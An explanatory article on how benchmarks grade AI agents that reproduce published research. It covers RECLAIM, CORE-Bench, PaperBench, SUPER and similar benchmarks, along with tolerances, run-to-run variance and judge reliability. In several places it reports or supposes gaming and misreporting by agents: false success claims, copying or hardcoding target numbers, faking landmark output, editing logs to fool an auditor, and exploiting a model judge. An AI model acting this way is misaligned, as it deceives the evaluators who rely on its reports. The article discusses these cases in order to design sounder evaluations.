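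Components that the paper omits cause a similar problem for full reimplementation, because the agent cannot know about them. Such omissions make up half of the discrepancies that Baumgärtner and Gurevych took from reproduction reports. In PaperBench, each paper's authors help with the rubric and clarifications, which reduces this risk only if they remember what their code does.

Grading against a reference can also penalize an agent for improving on it. Schwartz and colleagues found 308 economics articles in which a better mathematical method made a calculation more than ten times faster and often more accurate. Some of these improvements replace an approximation with an exact formula. If the exact answer differs from the authors' output by more than the tolerance, the grader will mark it wrong. FrontierCS 2 avoids this problem where it measures quality directly, but a single stored number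 from the authors' run is not enough to distinguish an improvement from a mistake.

The defense is weakest when people use the score to decide whether an agent can check research, as Siegel and colleagues hope journals will. A reviewer would want to know about the classifier's two learning rates, but a grader that compares only the accuracy would give full marks to an agent that noticed them and didn't report them, or to one that never opened the paper. High accuracy also doesn't show that code written by an agent follows the paper's method. Baumgärtner and Gurevych point out that a program can run perfectly and perform well while implementing a different one.

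Designers who know about a disagreement can write it into the task, for example by asking for the accuracy with each learning rate and for the rate that better explains the published figure. For the invented classifier, the gold answers would be about 84%, about 82.6% and 0.0005, and a simple program could grade all three. Designers could also state the learning rate in the instructions, but then the agent would not need to notice the problem.

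## How does a reported number become a target?

A paper can contain hundreds of numbers, but most would make poor targets. A benchmark designer needs a number that an agent can obtain with reasonable resources and a grader can compare fairly with the agent's answer. Whether a number qualifies depends mostly on what the authors say about how they got it.

### What the authors have to report

The authors have to name the dataset and say which part of it they used for testing. Suppose the authors of the invented review classifier wrote only that they tested it on 2,000 randomly chosen reviews. An agent would have to choose its own 2,000, and some reviews are harder than others. If the classifier has an 84.2% chance of being right about any one review, its accuracy on a random test set has a standard deviation of

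√(0.842 × 0.158 / 2,000) ≈ 0.008,

or 0.8 percentage points. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, found that this formula roughly matched the variation they observed in three real classification tasks. The difference between the authors' test set and the agent's would have a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, which is already more than the grader's tolerance of one point.

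The configuration matters too, because a results table often contains several similar numbers. TTPL, a method for finding short routes through thousands of cities, has an optional component. Its routes are 3.25% longer than the ideal without that component and 2.86% longer with it. Salunkhe and colleagues made the 3.25% a target in RECLAIM. An agent using Qwen3.6-27B tried to switch the component off, but TTPL's script interpreted "False" as true. The agent got 2.86% and reported success, although it had reproduced a different row of the table.

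A measure of spread, such as the standard deviation over several random seeds, shows how far a careful repeat might be from the reported number. Authors often leave it out. In RECLAIM, 62 of the 100 targets are single values that the agent must come close to, and only four of these are listed with a ± figure. If that figure is one standard deviation, about a third of faithful runs will fall outside it, so a benchmark can't simply use it as the tolerance.

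The experiment also has to be cheap enough to repeat for every agent. RECLAIM's 396 completed or partial runs cost $4,835, and GPU time accounted for 78% of that.

### The cheapest result that supports the claim

Salunkhe and colleagues look for the configuration in a paper that needs the least computation but still supports the central claim, whereas authors usually emphasize their largest model or widest set of tests. They fix the target before any agent runs. Their main example is *SharpZO* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which adapts CLIP, a model that matches images with text, by adjusting the prompt that accompanies each class name. This normally requires backpropagation, a memory-intensive calculation of how each adjustable number affects the error. SharpZO only runs the model and measures how well it does, so it could work on small devices.

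| Part of the target | SharpZO in RECLAIM |
|---|---|
| Configuration | The ViT-B/16 version of CLIP, tuned on 16 labelled images per class |
| Metric | Test accuracy |
| Value | 79.42% |
| Scope | The test set of EuroSAT, a collection of satellite images in ten classes |
| Accepted range | 75.4% to 83.4%, from RECLAIM's default tolerance of 5% of the value |
| Estimated cost | 0.07 H100-hours |

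The estimate of computing time starts from the authors' figure of 12.7 minutes on an A100, an older Nvidia processor that RECLAIM counts as 0.32 of an H100. The agent may use up to eight H100-hours, enough to repeat the experiment more than 100 times.

The target covers only part of the paper's claim. Yang and colleagues tested SharpZO on 11 tasks and report that it improves accuracy by up to 7% on average over earlier methods that also avoid backpropagation. An agent that gets 79.42% on EuroSAT has not run any of those earlier methods, so it has not shown that SharpZO beats them. The accepted range also extends about four points below the target, so a faulty version of SharpZO could lose much of its advantage and still pass.

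Salunkhe and colleagues require the parts of each target to fit together. For example, an average over 19 benchmarks cannot be the target for a run on ImageNet alone. But a configuration can specify more than is needed to reproduce the number. For CQ-DINO, a method for detecting objects in images, an agent evaluated the released model and matched three published precision figures to the last digit. The grader marked the attempt as not reproduced because the stored configuration described 24 passes of training. The agent could not have known this because RECLAIM withholds the configuration.

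### How close is close enough?

When authors state no tolerance, RECLAIM accepts any result within 5% of a single-value target. That margin is lenient for some results and strict for others.

LayerNorm Scaling changes how a language model adjusts its internal values during training. The published perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, is 25.76 with the method and 26.73 without it. The 5% tolerance around 25.76 accepts anything from about 24.5 to 27.0, so the published result without the method would also pass. DeepSeek-V4-Flash got 24.93 with the method and 25.07 without it. The attempt counted as a reproduction, although the method's advantage had shrunk from 0.97 to 0.14.

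For TAMI, a method for predicting links in changing networks, the target is an average precision of 98.89. An agent using Muse Spark 1.2 ran five seeds and got results between 98.88 and 98.92. The tolerance is nearly five points, about 300 times the standard deviation of those results, so an agent could make almost any mistake that lowered the score slightly and still pass.

A relative tolerance also depends on how the authors express the result. For the invented classifier, 5% of the 84.2% accuracy is about 4.2 points, so the 81.5% from the wrong library version passes. If the authors report the 15.8% error rate instead, 5% is only about 0.8 points, and the same run fails.

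Another 21 of RECLAIM's targets only require the new method to beat a baseline, so even 41% against 40% passes. This tests the comparison the authors care about, but if two methods were equally good, chance would put the new one ahead in about half of single runs. Bouthillier and colleagues recommend requiring a high enough probability that the new method wins in any one run. An agent would have to run both methods several times to estimate that probability.

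### The printed number or a rerun

RECLAIM takes its target numbers from the papers, so it can include papers without code, and a match supports the published result. However, nobody has shown that the targets are attainable on the benchmark's machines, and the agent can see them before it starts.

CORE-Bench's designers got its gold answers by running the code themselves, so the answers are attainable, and the designers can repeat a run to see how much the result varies. But this approach requires working code, and matching a gold answer doesn't show whether the code reproduces the number printed in the paper. Alizadeh and colleagues kept only results for which the run and the printed number agreed.

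*SUPER* could not use published numbers, because no paper reports results for experiments scaled down to as few as ten examples. Instead, it ran each expert's solution in its own environment and stored the output as the target. An agent therefore cannot copy the answer from the paper or recall it from training.

An answer can contain several values, and the agent's score is the share it gets right. To count as correct, a number must be within 0.01 of the gold answer. The experts' repeated runs had to agree within the same margin, so an agent should rarely fail by chance alone.

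How strict this margin is depends on the metric and its scale. Accuracy on ten examples moves in steps of 0.1, so a margin of 0.01 allows for rounding but not for a single different prediction. The invented classifier's results with two seeds match if they are written as 0.840 and 0.846, but not if they are written as 84.0 and 84.6. *SUPER*'s tasks specify the answer format, which prevents confusion between the two scales.

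### CORE-Bench's prediction interval

Siegel and colleagues set the tolerance from the results of running each capsule three times. They accept an answer if it falls within a 95% prediction interval, the range in which the next run should fall 95% of the time. This interval is wider than a confidence interval for the average because a single new run varies more than an average does.

The standard formula assumes that runs are independent and follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A new run differs from the true average with variance σ². The mean of n earlier runs also differs from the true average, with variance σ²/n. The difference between the new run and that mean therefore has variance σ²(1 + 1/n). Since σ is unknown, the designers have to estimate it with s, the standard deviation of their own runs, and a multiplier t from Student's t distribution allows for the error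 in that estimate. The interval is

mean ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n).

For three runs, t is 4.303 and the square root is 1.155, so the interval is the mean ± 4.97s.

Suppose three runs of the invented classifier give 84.0%, 84.2% and 84.6%. Their mean is 84.27% and s is about 0.31, so the interval extends 1.52 points in each direction, from about 82.7% to 85.8%. It excludes the 81.5% from the wrong library version and narrowly excludes the 82.6% that an agent would get with the learning rate printed in the paper.

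Much of this width comes from having only three runs.

| Number of runs | Half-width of the interval |
|---|---|
| 2 | 15.56s |
| 3 | 4.97s |
| 5 | 3.04s |
| 10 | 2.37s |
| 30 | 2.08s |

Three runs are also too few to estimate the spread reliably. If they had given 84.1%, 84.2% and 84.3%, the interval would have been only 83.7% to 84.7%. The 95% is an average over many such sets, so some questions will be much stricter than others. Because a task counts as solved only if every answer is right, a faithful agent would pass a task with three independent questions whose answers vary only about 86% of the time.

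When all three runs give the same result, s is zero and the interval has no width. This is usual because few CORE-Bench questions have answers that vary. A zero-width interval works well for a count or an axis label. But if every run prints 0.84233, an exact comparison rejects an agent whose machine prints 0.84234 or one that rounds to 0.842, though neither difference matters scientifically. Designers can avoid this by specifying the number of decimal places and setting a minimum tolerance to match.

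Identical results can also make a number look more stable than it is. If three runs with the same seed on the same machine give the same number, another seed or machine could still give a different one.

### Why faithful runs differ

Bouthillier and colleagues treat a published score as one draw from a distribution of possible scores. To measure that distribution, they trained models for five tasks, including classifying images and judging the sentiment of a sentence. For each source of chance, such as a model's starting weights or the order of the training examples, they tried 200 seeds and kept everything else fixed. The choice of data caused the most variance. Starting weights generally caused less than half as much, and the order of the examples and the search for good hyperparameters each caused about as much as the starting weights. Overall, the variation was about as large as the typical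 improvement from one published method to the next.

A reproduction avoids much of the largest source of variation if the authors release their exact data split. SharpZO's configuration specifies 16 training images per class, but if the seed determines which 16, changing the seed also changes the data and this variation can return.

Results can differ even with every seed fixed, because a parallel processor may add numbers in a different order and round them differently. Bouthillier and colleagues ran 200 more trainings to measure this noise separately. Changing the hardware can also force changes to the software. Some libraries have no ready-made version for the ARM processors in RECLAIM's machines, so agents had to build those libraries or find substitutes. In one substitute, a setting had the opposite meaning from the original and made training fail, which the agent noticed and fixed.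 A substitute that shifted the result by half a point would be much harder to notice.

Authors can make a target harder to hit by reporting only their best seed. Suppose a classifier averages 83.0% with a standard deviation of one point. The best of ten runs will typically be about 84.5%. If the authors report that figure and the grader accepts anything within one point, a single faithful run will pass only about 30% of the time, compared with 68% if they report the average. The agent could raise its chance to about 66% by trying three seeds and submitting the best, without improving its work.

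RECLAIM instructs agents to find out whether a number comes from one evaluation, an average over seeds or the best result of a search, and to repeat the same procedure. That works only if the original authors say which procedure they used.

The agent also adds variation, because it may write different code each time. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a set of software bugs to fix. An agent's score on the whole benchmark differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run. The standard deviation was above 1.5 points even at temperature 0, which is meant to make a model's output as predictable as possible.

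In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) asked agents to improve a program that predicts flight delays, and ran each of six combinations of agent and model 52 times. They scored the finished programs by AUC, the probability that the program ranks a delayed flight above a punctual one. The typical standard deviation between identical runs was 0.0107, larger than the 0.0095 gap between the average scores of the best and worst combinations. Retraining a finished program from scratch changed its AUC by only about 0.0002, so almost all of the variation came from differences in the code the agents wrote.

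An agent has less freedom when reproducing a result than when answering an open-ended request to improve a program, so its choices probably matter less. The tolerance should still allow only for differences between runs of the same correct program. If it also allows for differences between the programs that agents write, programs with mistakes will pass.

### The 76 runs outside tolerance

In RECLAIM, 76 attempts appeared faithful but missed the target. If chance explained all of these misses, the overall success rate would rise from 18% to 37%. The effect would be largest for the strongest agents. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Muse Spark 1.2 account for 53 of the 76, while MiniMax-M2.7 accounts for only seven, mostly because it more often failed earlier.

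Some of the misses are clearly not due to chance. A language model sorted the attempts into categories. In one of the 76, the agent had to show that a new training method beat an older one, but its own time limit stopped the older method's training after 205 steps.

Other cases are ambiguous. SemCoT, a method that shortens a language model's reasoning, has a target of about 46% on a set of arithmetic word problems. MiniMax-M2.7 ran the authors' code and got 39%. The authors' test file contained 200 problems, but their paper describes 300. With 200 problems, the formula used for the classifier's test set gives a standard deviation of 3.5 points, while the 5% tolerance allows only 2.3 points. An agent whose program was as good as the authors' could easily miss the target on a different set of problems. But the gap of seven points is about two standard deviations, so chance is not an especially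 good explanation.

People could investigate by running the authors' code several times on the same machines.

| Results of the human reruns | Most likely reason for the agent's 39% |
|---|---|
| All close to 46% | The agent made a mistake |
| Spread from 38% to 47% | Chance |
| All close to 39% | The released files or the machines differ from the authors', or the printed number is wrong |

Salunkhe and colleagues did not do this because of the work involved and the need to confirm the intended procedure with every paper's authors.

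Rerunning the agent's finished program would be a check that takes less compute. The SemCoT experiment took 0.84 H100-hours, and the agent stopped with 31 of its 32 hours unused, enough for more than 30 further runs. These would show how much the result varies between seeds. But even if they all came out near 39%, the program could still contain a mistake that affects every run.

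## Who or what decides whether the agent succeeded?

The grader is usually a program or a language model because people take too long. In early trials for PaperBench, Starace and colleagues found that an expert needed tens of hours to grade an attempt at one paper. Some graders look only at the agent's answer. Others examine the code or the logs of the run, because an agent can report the correct number without running the experiment, or do useful work and still report a wrong one.

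### Matching the answer

The simplest grader is a program that compares the agent's answers with gold answers. It costs almost nothing to run and always scores the same answer the same way. Because it checks only the answers, an agent can use a different library or rewrite a script without losing credit. *SUPER* uses this method for its expert tasks, whose answers can include both numbers and text, such as a model's predictions.

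When a task has several answers, the designers have to decide how to score a partly correct set. SUPER gives credit for the share of values that are correct, while CORE-Bench gives none unless all of them are. Suppose a task about the invented review classifier asks for the number of test reviews, the accuracy and the topic with the most errors. An agent that never gets the training script to work can still count the reviews, so it would score 33% under SUPER's rule and zero under CORE-Bench's.

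CORE-Bench's rule prevents an agent from getting a respectable score by answering only the easy questions. But an agent that misread one label on a plot gets the same score as one that never installed the software. The rule also makes tasks with more questions harder. An agent with a 90% chance of getting each answer right, independently of the others, would solve 90% of tasks with one question but only 73% of tasks with three. CORE-Bench has about two questions per paper, so the effect is moderate.

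Answer matching cannot detect copying, so it works best when the agent has nothing to copy. This is the case in *SUPER*, whose experiments are too small to appear in any paper. In RECLAIM, the agent knows the target from the start, so a program that only compared numbers would pass any agent that repeated the target.

### Signs of progress

Matching answers tells developers little about weak agents, because an agent that loads the data but never trains a model scores the same as one that fails at the first command. *SUPER* therefore identifies two to six landmarks in each expert's solution, which are pieces of output that show a step has run, such as a progress bar reaching 100% or a message that training is complete. An agent's landmark score is the percentage of these that appear anywhere in its output.

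A landmark shows that a step ran, but not that it ran correctly. If an agent trains the classifier with the wrong word-splitting library, the script still prints its completion message, and the agent can get a perfect landmark score with 81.5% accuracy. Conversely, an agent that loads the reviews with its own code may never produce the expected progress bar, and so lose credit for correct work. Since the check only searches for text, an agent could also get credit by printing the message itself. Landmarks are therefore a poor measure of success, though they help developers see where agents get stuck.

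*SUPER*'s automatically generated tasks have no expert solutions, and therefore no landmarks, so they only require the main script to run without an error. DeployBench's results suggest that such a check can miss many failures. Many of its failed installations produced no recognizable error, so checking only for errors would have passed 68% of all installations instead of 29%.

### Testing the code

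When the agent has to restore a deleted function, the grader can call the new function with chosen inputs and check the output. LMR-BENCH does this with unit tests, short programs that each check one piece of behavior. These tests take little compute and don't rely on the agent's account of its work, but someone has to write them for every function.

Tests that take their expected values from the authors' code can reject a function that is just as good. Suppose the invented paper says that each topic's weight should be inversely proportional to how common the topic is. The authors' function scales the weights to average 1, while the agent's function scales them to add up to 1.

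| Topic's share of reviews | Authors' weight | Agent's weight |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.58 | 0.19 |
| 30% | 0.97 | 0.32 |
| 20% | 1.45 | 0.48 |

Both sets of weights have the same proportions. If the training script divides the total error by the sum of the weights, as some common libraries do, both functions train the same classifier. A test that checks for 0.58 would still fail the agent. The designers could avoid this by stating the scale in the task or by testing the ratios between the weights. Neither precaution helps when the designers don't know that the code differs from the paper, as with the network layer whose code limits two numbers to between 0 and 1.

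Tests can also be too easy. If every test used equally common topics, the correct weights would all be 1, so a function that ignored how common each topic was would pass. AutoExperiment compares the results of the whole experiment, so it would accept both scales in the table, but its 5% margin can also let a faulty function through.

### Grading with a tree of criteria

An agent that rebuilds a whole paper produces too much work for a few tests to cover. For each PaperBench paper, Starace and colleagues wrote a tree-shaped rubric that the agent never sees. The root requirement is that the agent has reproduced the paper's core contributions. Each contribution has a branch, which divides into more specific requirements until an expert who knows the paper could check each one in under 15 minutes. The 20 rubrics have 8,316 of these final requirements, called leaves.

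A leaf is either passed or failed, and there are three kinds:

- **Code Development** leaves ask whether the source code appears to implement something correctly.
- **Execution** leaves ask whether a particular step ran, such as an evaluation on every dataset in a table.
- **Result Match** leaves ask whether the output agrees with a result in the paper. The result can be a direction instead of a number, for example that removing a component lowers the average score in every setup.

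The Result Match leaves would be enough on their own to identify a perfect reimplementation. The other two kinds of leaf give partial credit to an agent that writes sound code but never gets the right result.

Before grading, Starace and colleagues copy the agent's files to a new machine and run its main script, `reproduce.sh`. An agent without this script fails every Execution and Result Match leaf. The rerun produces new output files, so an agent gets no credit for results it typed into a file. The rerun is less effective at catching a number hidden in the code, because the grader does not see the source code when it checks a Result Match leaf. The scripts could run for up to 12 hours but took an average of 5.5 minutes, so few agents can have attempted the full experiments.

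Each leaf scores 1 or 0, and each node above it gets the weighted average of the nodes directly below it:

score = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …),

where s is the score of a lower node and w is its weight. People set the weights by importance, not difficulty. A small rubric for the invented classifier might have two branches, with the weighting rule counting twice as much as data preparation.

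| Branch | Leaf | Kind | Weight | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighting rule (weight 2) | Code gives rare topics more weight | Code Development | 1 | 1 |
| | Training finishes with and without the rule | Execution | 1 | 1 |
| | Accuracy is within one point of 84.2% | Result Match | 2 | 0 |
| Data preparation (weight 1) | Code divides the reviews as in the paper | Code Development | 2 | 1 |
| | Code treats punctuation as in the paper | Code Development | 1 | 0 |

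The first branch scores (1 + 1 + 0)/4 = 0.50, and the second scores (2 + 0)/3 ≈ 0.67. The whole submission scores

(2 × 0.50 + 1 × 0.67) / 3 ≈ 0.56.

This agent gets 56% without obtaining the paper's main result. If the accuracy leaf had a weight of 6 instead of 2, the same work would get 39%. A PaperBench score therefore depends on what the rubric's writers considered important, and is not the share of results an agent reproduced.

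### How reliable is a model judge?

In PaperBench, a language model grades each leaf of the rubric separately. It receives the paper, the whole rubric, the leaf's requirement and the agent's files. If the files don't all fit in its context, the model ranks them by relevance and reads only the top ten, so it can miss code in the others.

To test the judge, Starace and colleagues graded partial reimplementations of five papers by hand, then compared the judge's verdicts with theirs. They report an F1 score, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of the judge's passes that people also passed, and recall is the share of people's passes that the judge found. F1 is

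2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

| Judge | F1 | Cost per submission |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.49 | $0 |
| GPT-4o | 0.73 | $120 |
| o3-mini | 0.83 | $66 |
| o1 | 0.84 | $830 |

PaperBench uses o3-mini as its judge because it was almost as good as o1 at less than a tenth of the cost. It agreed with people on 83% of leaves, the individual requirements in the grading rubric. Averaging hundreds of leaves cancels out some of the judge's mistakes, but not all of them. If the judge misgraded 17% of the leaves an agent satisfied and 17% of those it did not, an agent that satisfied 10% of equally weighted leaves would appear to satisfy 24%, and one that satisfied 90% would appear to satisfy 76%, so the scores would understate the difference between good and bad agents.

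The judge cannot have been this lenient with the weakest agents, since one of them averaged only 2.6% on the benchmark. Its error rate must therefore depend on the submission, and a test on five papers gives only a rough idea of how accurately it grades other submissions. Starace and colleagues did not test the judge on submissions designed to fool it and left that to later work.

Today's judges should be much better than o3-mini, given how quickly models have improved at finding errors in research. Good judging has also become cheaper. In policy research, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott found that the lowest price for detecting half of the errors fell about 90-fold in a year. But a new judge may score the same submission differently, so developers who switch judges have to regrade old submissions before comparing them with new ones.

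#### What the code-only version gives up

PaperBench Code-Dev is a cheaper version that grades only the Code Development leaves. Nobody has to run the submission, the agent doesn't need a GPU, and grading costs about $10 per paper instead of $66. The hypothetical submission would score 89% instead of 56%, because the failed accuracy leaf no longer counts.

The code-only version cannot detect code that looks right but crashes or gives the wrong result. For agents using o1, code-only and full scores had a correlation of 0.48, so one accounts for about 23% of the variation in the other. Starace and colleagues recommend the cheaper, code-only version only as a noisy first indication.

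#### Rubrics written by models

Having models write the rubrics would save the weeks of work that each PaperBench rubric took. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Hughes, 2026) introduces Replica, a set of tasks with automatically generated rubrics. Hughes reports that its judge gives consistent scores that agree with human assessment. The project used these scores to train Faraday, a fairly small model that directs coding agents. Faraday then beat Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on tasks it had not been trained on.

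A judge has to be more reliable when it is used for training than for testing, because a model trained on its scores can learn to exploit its mistakes. This would also raise the model's scores on new tasks graded by the same judge. The best check would be for people to grade the trained model's submissions, since a judge that is accurate on ordinary work can still misgrade work optimized for its scores.

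### Auditing the evidence

Because RECLAIM's agents know the target, Salunkhe and colleagues grade how an agent got its number as well as the number itself. Their auditor, Claude Sonnet 5, reads each run's logs, output files and final report, and treats the report's claims as unproven. It traces every reported number to the command that produced it and checks whether the command used the right data and settings. If the logs leave a question open, the auditor can write a program to recalculate the result from saved output, but it never repeats the experiment. For the invented classifier, it could count the correct predictions itself.

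The auditor then gives a score from 0 to 10, which determines the verdict.

| Score | What the auditor found | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | The right experiment met the target, with any randomness controlled or averaged | Reproduced |
| 9 | The same, but from a single run without a fixed seed | Reproduced |
| 8 | The target was met, with minor reservations | Reproduced |
| 7 | The result just missed, or it met the target but a doubt about the procedure remains | Partial |
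| 6 | The agent measured the right quantity but clearly missed the target | Partial |
| 5 | The agent had to rebuild the evaluation, did so honestly and missed | Not reproduced |
| 4 | The experiment ran, but with large departures or untested code | Not reproduced |
| 3 | Resources ran out during the right experiment | Not reproduced |
| 2 | The code failed early or addressed the wrong task | Not reproduced |
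| 1 | Nothing shows that the code ran, but the agent made no false claim | Unverifiable |
| 0 | The agent broke the rules on honest evidence | Disqualified |

An honest failure therefore scores higher than a dishonest success. Of the 73 successes, 52 scored 8, which means success with a reservation.

The auditor also labels each problem it finds by type and severity. If any problem is of high severity, a separate program replaces the auditor's score with zero, which happened in 53 runs. High-severity problems include copying a number from the paper, writing the answer into the code, and reporting a different quantity in place of the target. The program also reduces a score of 6 or more to 1 if the auditor found no evidence that the code ran. Under these rules, a run can't keep a high score once the auditor has identified a serious problem, but the auditor still decides which problems are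 serious.

The lowest scores are not entirely consistent, because the written rules allow either 0 or 1 for a number with no record of how it was produced, depending on which part the auditor applies. Salunkhe and colleagues acknowledge this. The inconsistency doesn't affect the count of successes, but it means the number of disqualified runs is not an exact count of dishonest ones.

A more serious weakness is that the agent can edit the folder that holds the evidence, including the log of its own commands, and no check would detect the change. A careless false claim will probably contradict the logs, but an agent that altered the logs to match its claim might not be caught. Designers could prevent this by keeping a second copy of the logs where the agent cannot reach it.

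#### The check against human graders

Three people graded the 396 runs that started, using the same rules and without seeing the auditor's scores. Measured against their verdicts, the auditor had an F1 of 0.82 for identifying successful reproductions. If the human graders also found 73 successes, they and the auditor would have agreed on about 60 of them, and each side would have accepted about 13 runs that the other rejected.

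The F1 of 0.82 for RECLAIM's auditor is further above chance than the 0.83 for PaperBench's judge. RECLAIM's auditor judges whole runs, few of which succeed, and picking 18% of them at random would give an F1 of only about 0.18. PaperBench's judge grades single leaves, and random guessing gets 0.49 in its test.

Only one person graded each run, so nobody knows how often two people would have disagreed. Some of the auditor's apparent mistakes may be errors by the human grader. The human graders also read the same files as the auditor, so a well-forged log could have fooled both.

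#### What the agents claimed

At the end of each run, the agent states whether it reproduced the result. Agents claimed success in 128 runs, while the auditor confirmed 73. The results for individual models show that agents sometimes claimed too little as well as too much.

| Model | Claimed | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 43 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 19 | 27 |
| Qwen3.6-27B and Muse Spark 1.2 together | 66 | 36 |
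| All four | 128 | 73 |

The auditor must have rejected at least 33 of MiniMax-M2.7's claims and at least 30 from Qwen3.6-27B and Muse Spark 1.2 combined. That is at least 63 rejected claims, more than the overall difference of 55. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had at least eight confirmed successes that it did not claim. It may have judged its own work too harshly, or its statement may have been unreadable, as happened in some runs. A benchmark that relied on the agents' own verdicts would have ranked MiniMax-M2.7 far above DeepSeek-V4-Flash, although DeepSeek-V4-Flash had almost three times as many confirmed successes.

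Having another model read only the final write-up does not solve this problem. Salunkhe and colleagues cite one study in which model reviewers gave machine-written papers an average of 6.1 out of 10, while people gave the same papers 3.8. In another study, the share of machine-written papers rated as comparable to human work ranged from 14% to 82%, depending on which model judged them.

### When different teams reach different verdicts

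Hugging Face's public ICML 2026 Open Reproductions challenge used a model judge on a much larger scale. *ICML 2026 Agent Repro* (Hugging Face, 2026) explains that participants published their agents' results in logbooks, which the judge checked, and that several teams could test the same paper. According to Abid, 1,221 participants produced 6,816 logbooks on the 2,226 papers.

Nobody had established the right answers beforehand, so the judge had to rely on the evidence in each logbook. Hugging Face instructed agents to run experiments through a tool that records the exact command, its output and its running time. Agents also had to publish their code and data, and label any scaled-down experiment a "toy". The organizers told the judge not to trust the agents' own conclusions, just as Salunkhe and colleagues told their auditor. However, full records of what the agents did were required only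 for two special prizes, so the judge could not always see what an agent had tried and left out.

The 242 papers with conflicting results are 11% of those examined. That percentage understates how often repeated attempts disagree, because a paper with only one logbook cannot have a conflict. Papers had about three logbooks on average, but popular ones may have had many more.

One of the conflicts shows that the judge can give contradictory verdicts on the same claim even when each verdict fits the evidence in its logbook. In a reply to ProCreations, the participant in second place, another user describes two logbooks about a mathematical claim that covers values of a parameter up to and including 2/3. ProCreations tested the claim at exactly 2/3 and found that it failed. Another team tested four values between 0.1 and 0.5, where the claim held, and dismissed a failure at 0.66 as slow convergence.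 The judge marked the claim as falsified in the first logbook and verified in the second.

By that user's unofficial count, the same judge model, GLM-5.2, had marked 405 claims from 240 papers as both verified and falsified. Of the 267 claims that ProCreations had falsified, another team had verified 142. The scoring may have added to these conflicts by giving agents a reason to prefer a firm conclusion. A claim earned two points if it was either verified or falsified, one point for a toy test and none for an inconclusive result.

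A single verdict is therefore best read as a judgment of one attempt, and anyone who wants to know whether the paper is right has to compare what the attempts tested. In the example, the falsification deserves more weight because one counterexample is enough to disprove a claim about every value in a range. But falsifications can also be wrong, as the organizers found when they rechecked them. Some verifications were wrong too, and Abid describes confirmed counterexamples that short experiments had missed because they appeared only after a long run.

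Agreement between teams is also weaker evidence if they use similar agents and the same judge, because they may all make the same mistake. If two logbooks had both recorded tests only of values up to 0.5, they would have contained the same wrong conclusion.

People who repeat the same analysis also get different results. In *The reliability of replications* (2025), which calls reproduction "replication", 85 teams tried to reproduce the results of one study on immigration and policy preferences. Among teams with the original code, 95.7% of results matched the original in sign and in whether they were statistically significant. Without the code, the figure was 89.3%. Exact matches to two decimal places were less common, at 76.9% with the code and 48.1% without it. Some disagreement between careful attempts is therefore normal, and a benchmark that runs each agent once per paper cannot detect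 it.

### Choosing a grader

| Method | Cost of grading | Treatment of alternative solutions | Resistance to false reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer matching | Almost nothing once the gold answers exist | Accepts any route to the same answer | Good only if the agent cannot find the answer elsewhere |
| Landmarks | Little, but people must choose them for each task | May penalize a different route | Poor, because the agent can print the expected text |
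| Check for errors | Almost nothing | Accepts any script that finishes | Poor, because a wrong result also passes |
| Unit tests | Little, but people must write them | Rejects code whose output differs from the reference | Good, because the grader runs the code |
| Rubric with a model judge | $66 per attempt in PaperBench, plus weeks of writing per paper | Accepts different code that meets the criteria | Fair, because the grader reruns the code but may misread it |
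| Evidence audit | A few minutes of a model's work per run | Accepts any faithful method | Fair, because the auditor checks the logs but the agent can edit them |
| Several public attempts | One model verdict per attempt, plus the cost of the extra attempts | Accepts any well-documented test | Fair, because other teams can check the evidence |

When an agent only has to run existing code to get a result, comparing that result with a hidden gold answer is one of the best ways to judge success. The comparison is cheap and consistent, and a persuasive report doesn't help the agent. Using a model as the judge makes more sense when the agent has to rebuild a method, because no single answer can show how much of the method the agent got right.

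An audit would be more reliable if the designers also reran the successful attempts. RECLAIM already asks each agent for one command that should reproduce its number from a clean start. GPU time cost about $9.50 per run, so repeating all 73 successes would cost roughly $700, or less if the command repeats only the final experiment. RECLAIM deletes each agent's installation after the run, so the designers would have to reinstall the software, but this would also show whether the result depends on a change the agent never recorded. To find good work that the auditor wrongly rejected, people would also have to check a sample of the failures, starting with the runs that scored 7.

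## When does a score reflect a faulty task instead of the agent?

An agent can fail a task because the stored answer is wrong, or pass it because somebody left the answer in the repository. Readers can't detect either problem from the score alone. CORE-Bench had tasks with each problem, and people found most of them only after agents had become very good at the benchmark.

### How the best score on CORE-Bench reached 95%

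In 2024, the best agent that Siegel and colleagues tested solved 21% of CORE-Bench's Hard tasks. By late November 2025, the highest score with their CORE-Agent scaffold was 51%, from Claude Opus 4.1, while the newer Opus 4.5 scored 42%. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, then ran Opus 4.5 with Claude Code and told the benchmark's makers that it did far better. They checked his results and published them within days in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* (2025).

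| Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench Hard | Tasks solved | Score |
|---|---|---|
| With CORE-Agent | 19 of 45 | 42% |
| With Claude Code | 35 of 45 | 78% |
| With Claude Code, after corrections | 42 of 44 | 95% |

The makers corrected the score from 35 solved tasks to 42 by accepting the agent's answers to eight tasks and removing one impossible task, which needed a dataset from a dead web address. Eight additional solved tasks would have brought the total to 43, so either the removed task or one of the eight must already have counted as solved.

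Of the ten tasks Opus 4.5 failed with Claude Code, only two were its own fault, because it could not resolve conflicts between packages or find the relevant result. Some of the other eight failed because the prediction interval has no width when a task's answer never varies, so a rounded answer falls outside it. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a grader that rejected 96.12 because the stored answer began 96.124991. Other questions had more than one reasonable interpretation, and Opus 4.5 sometimes used a correct method that the makers had not expected.

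### How much the scaffold changes the score

About two thirds of the rise from 42% to 95% came with the change of scaffold, before anyone regraded an answer. In the makers' comparison of four Claude models, the scaffold's effect varied by model.

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |

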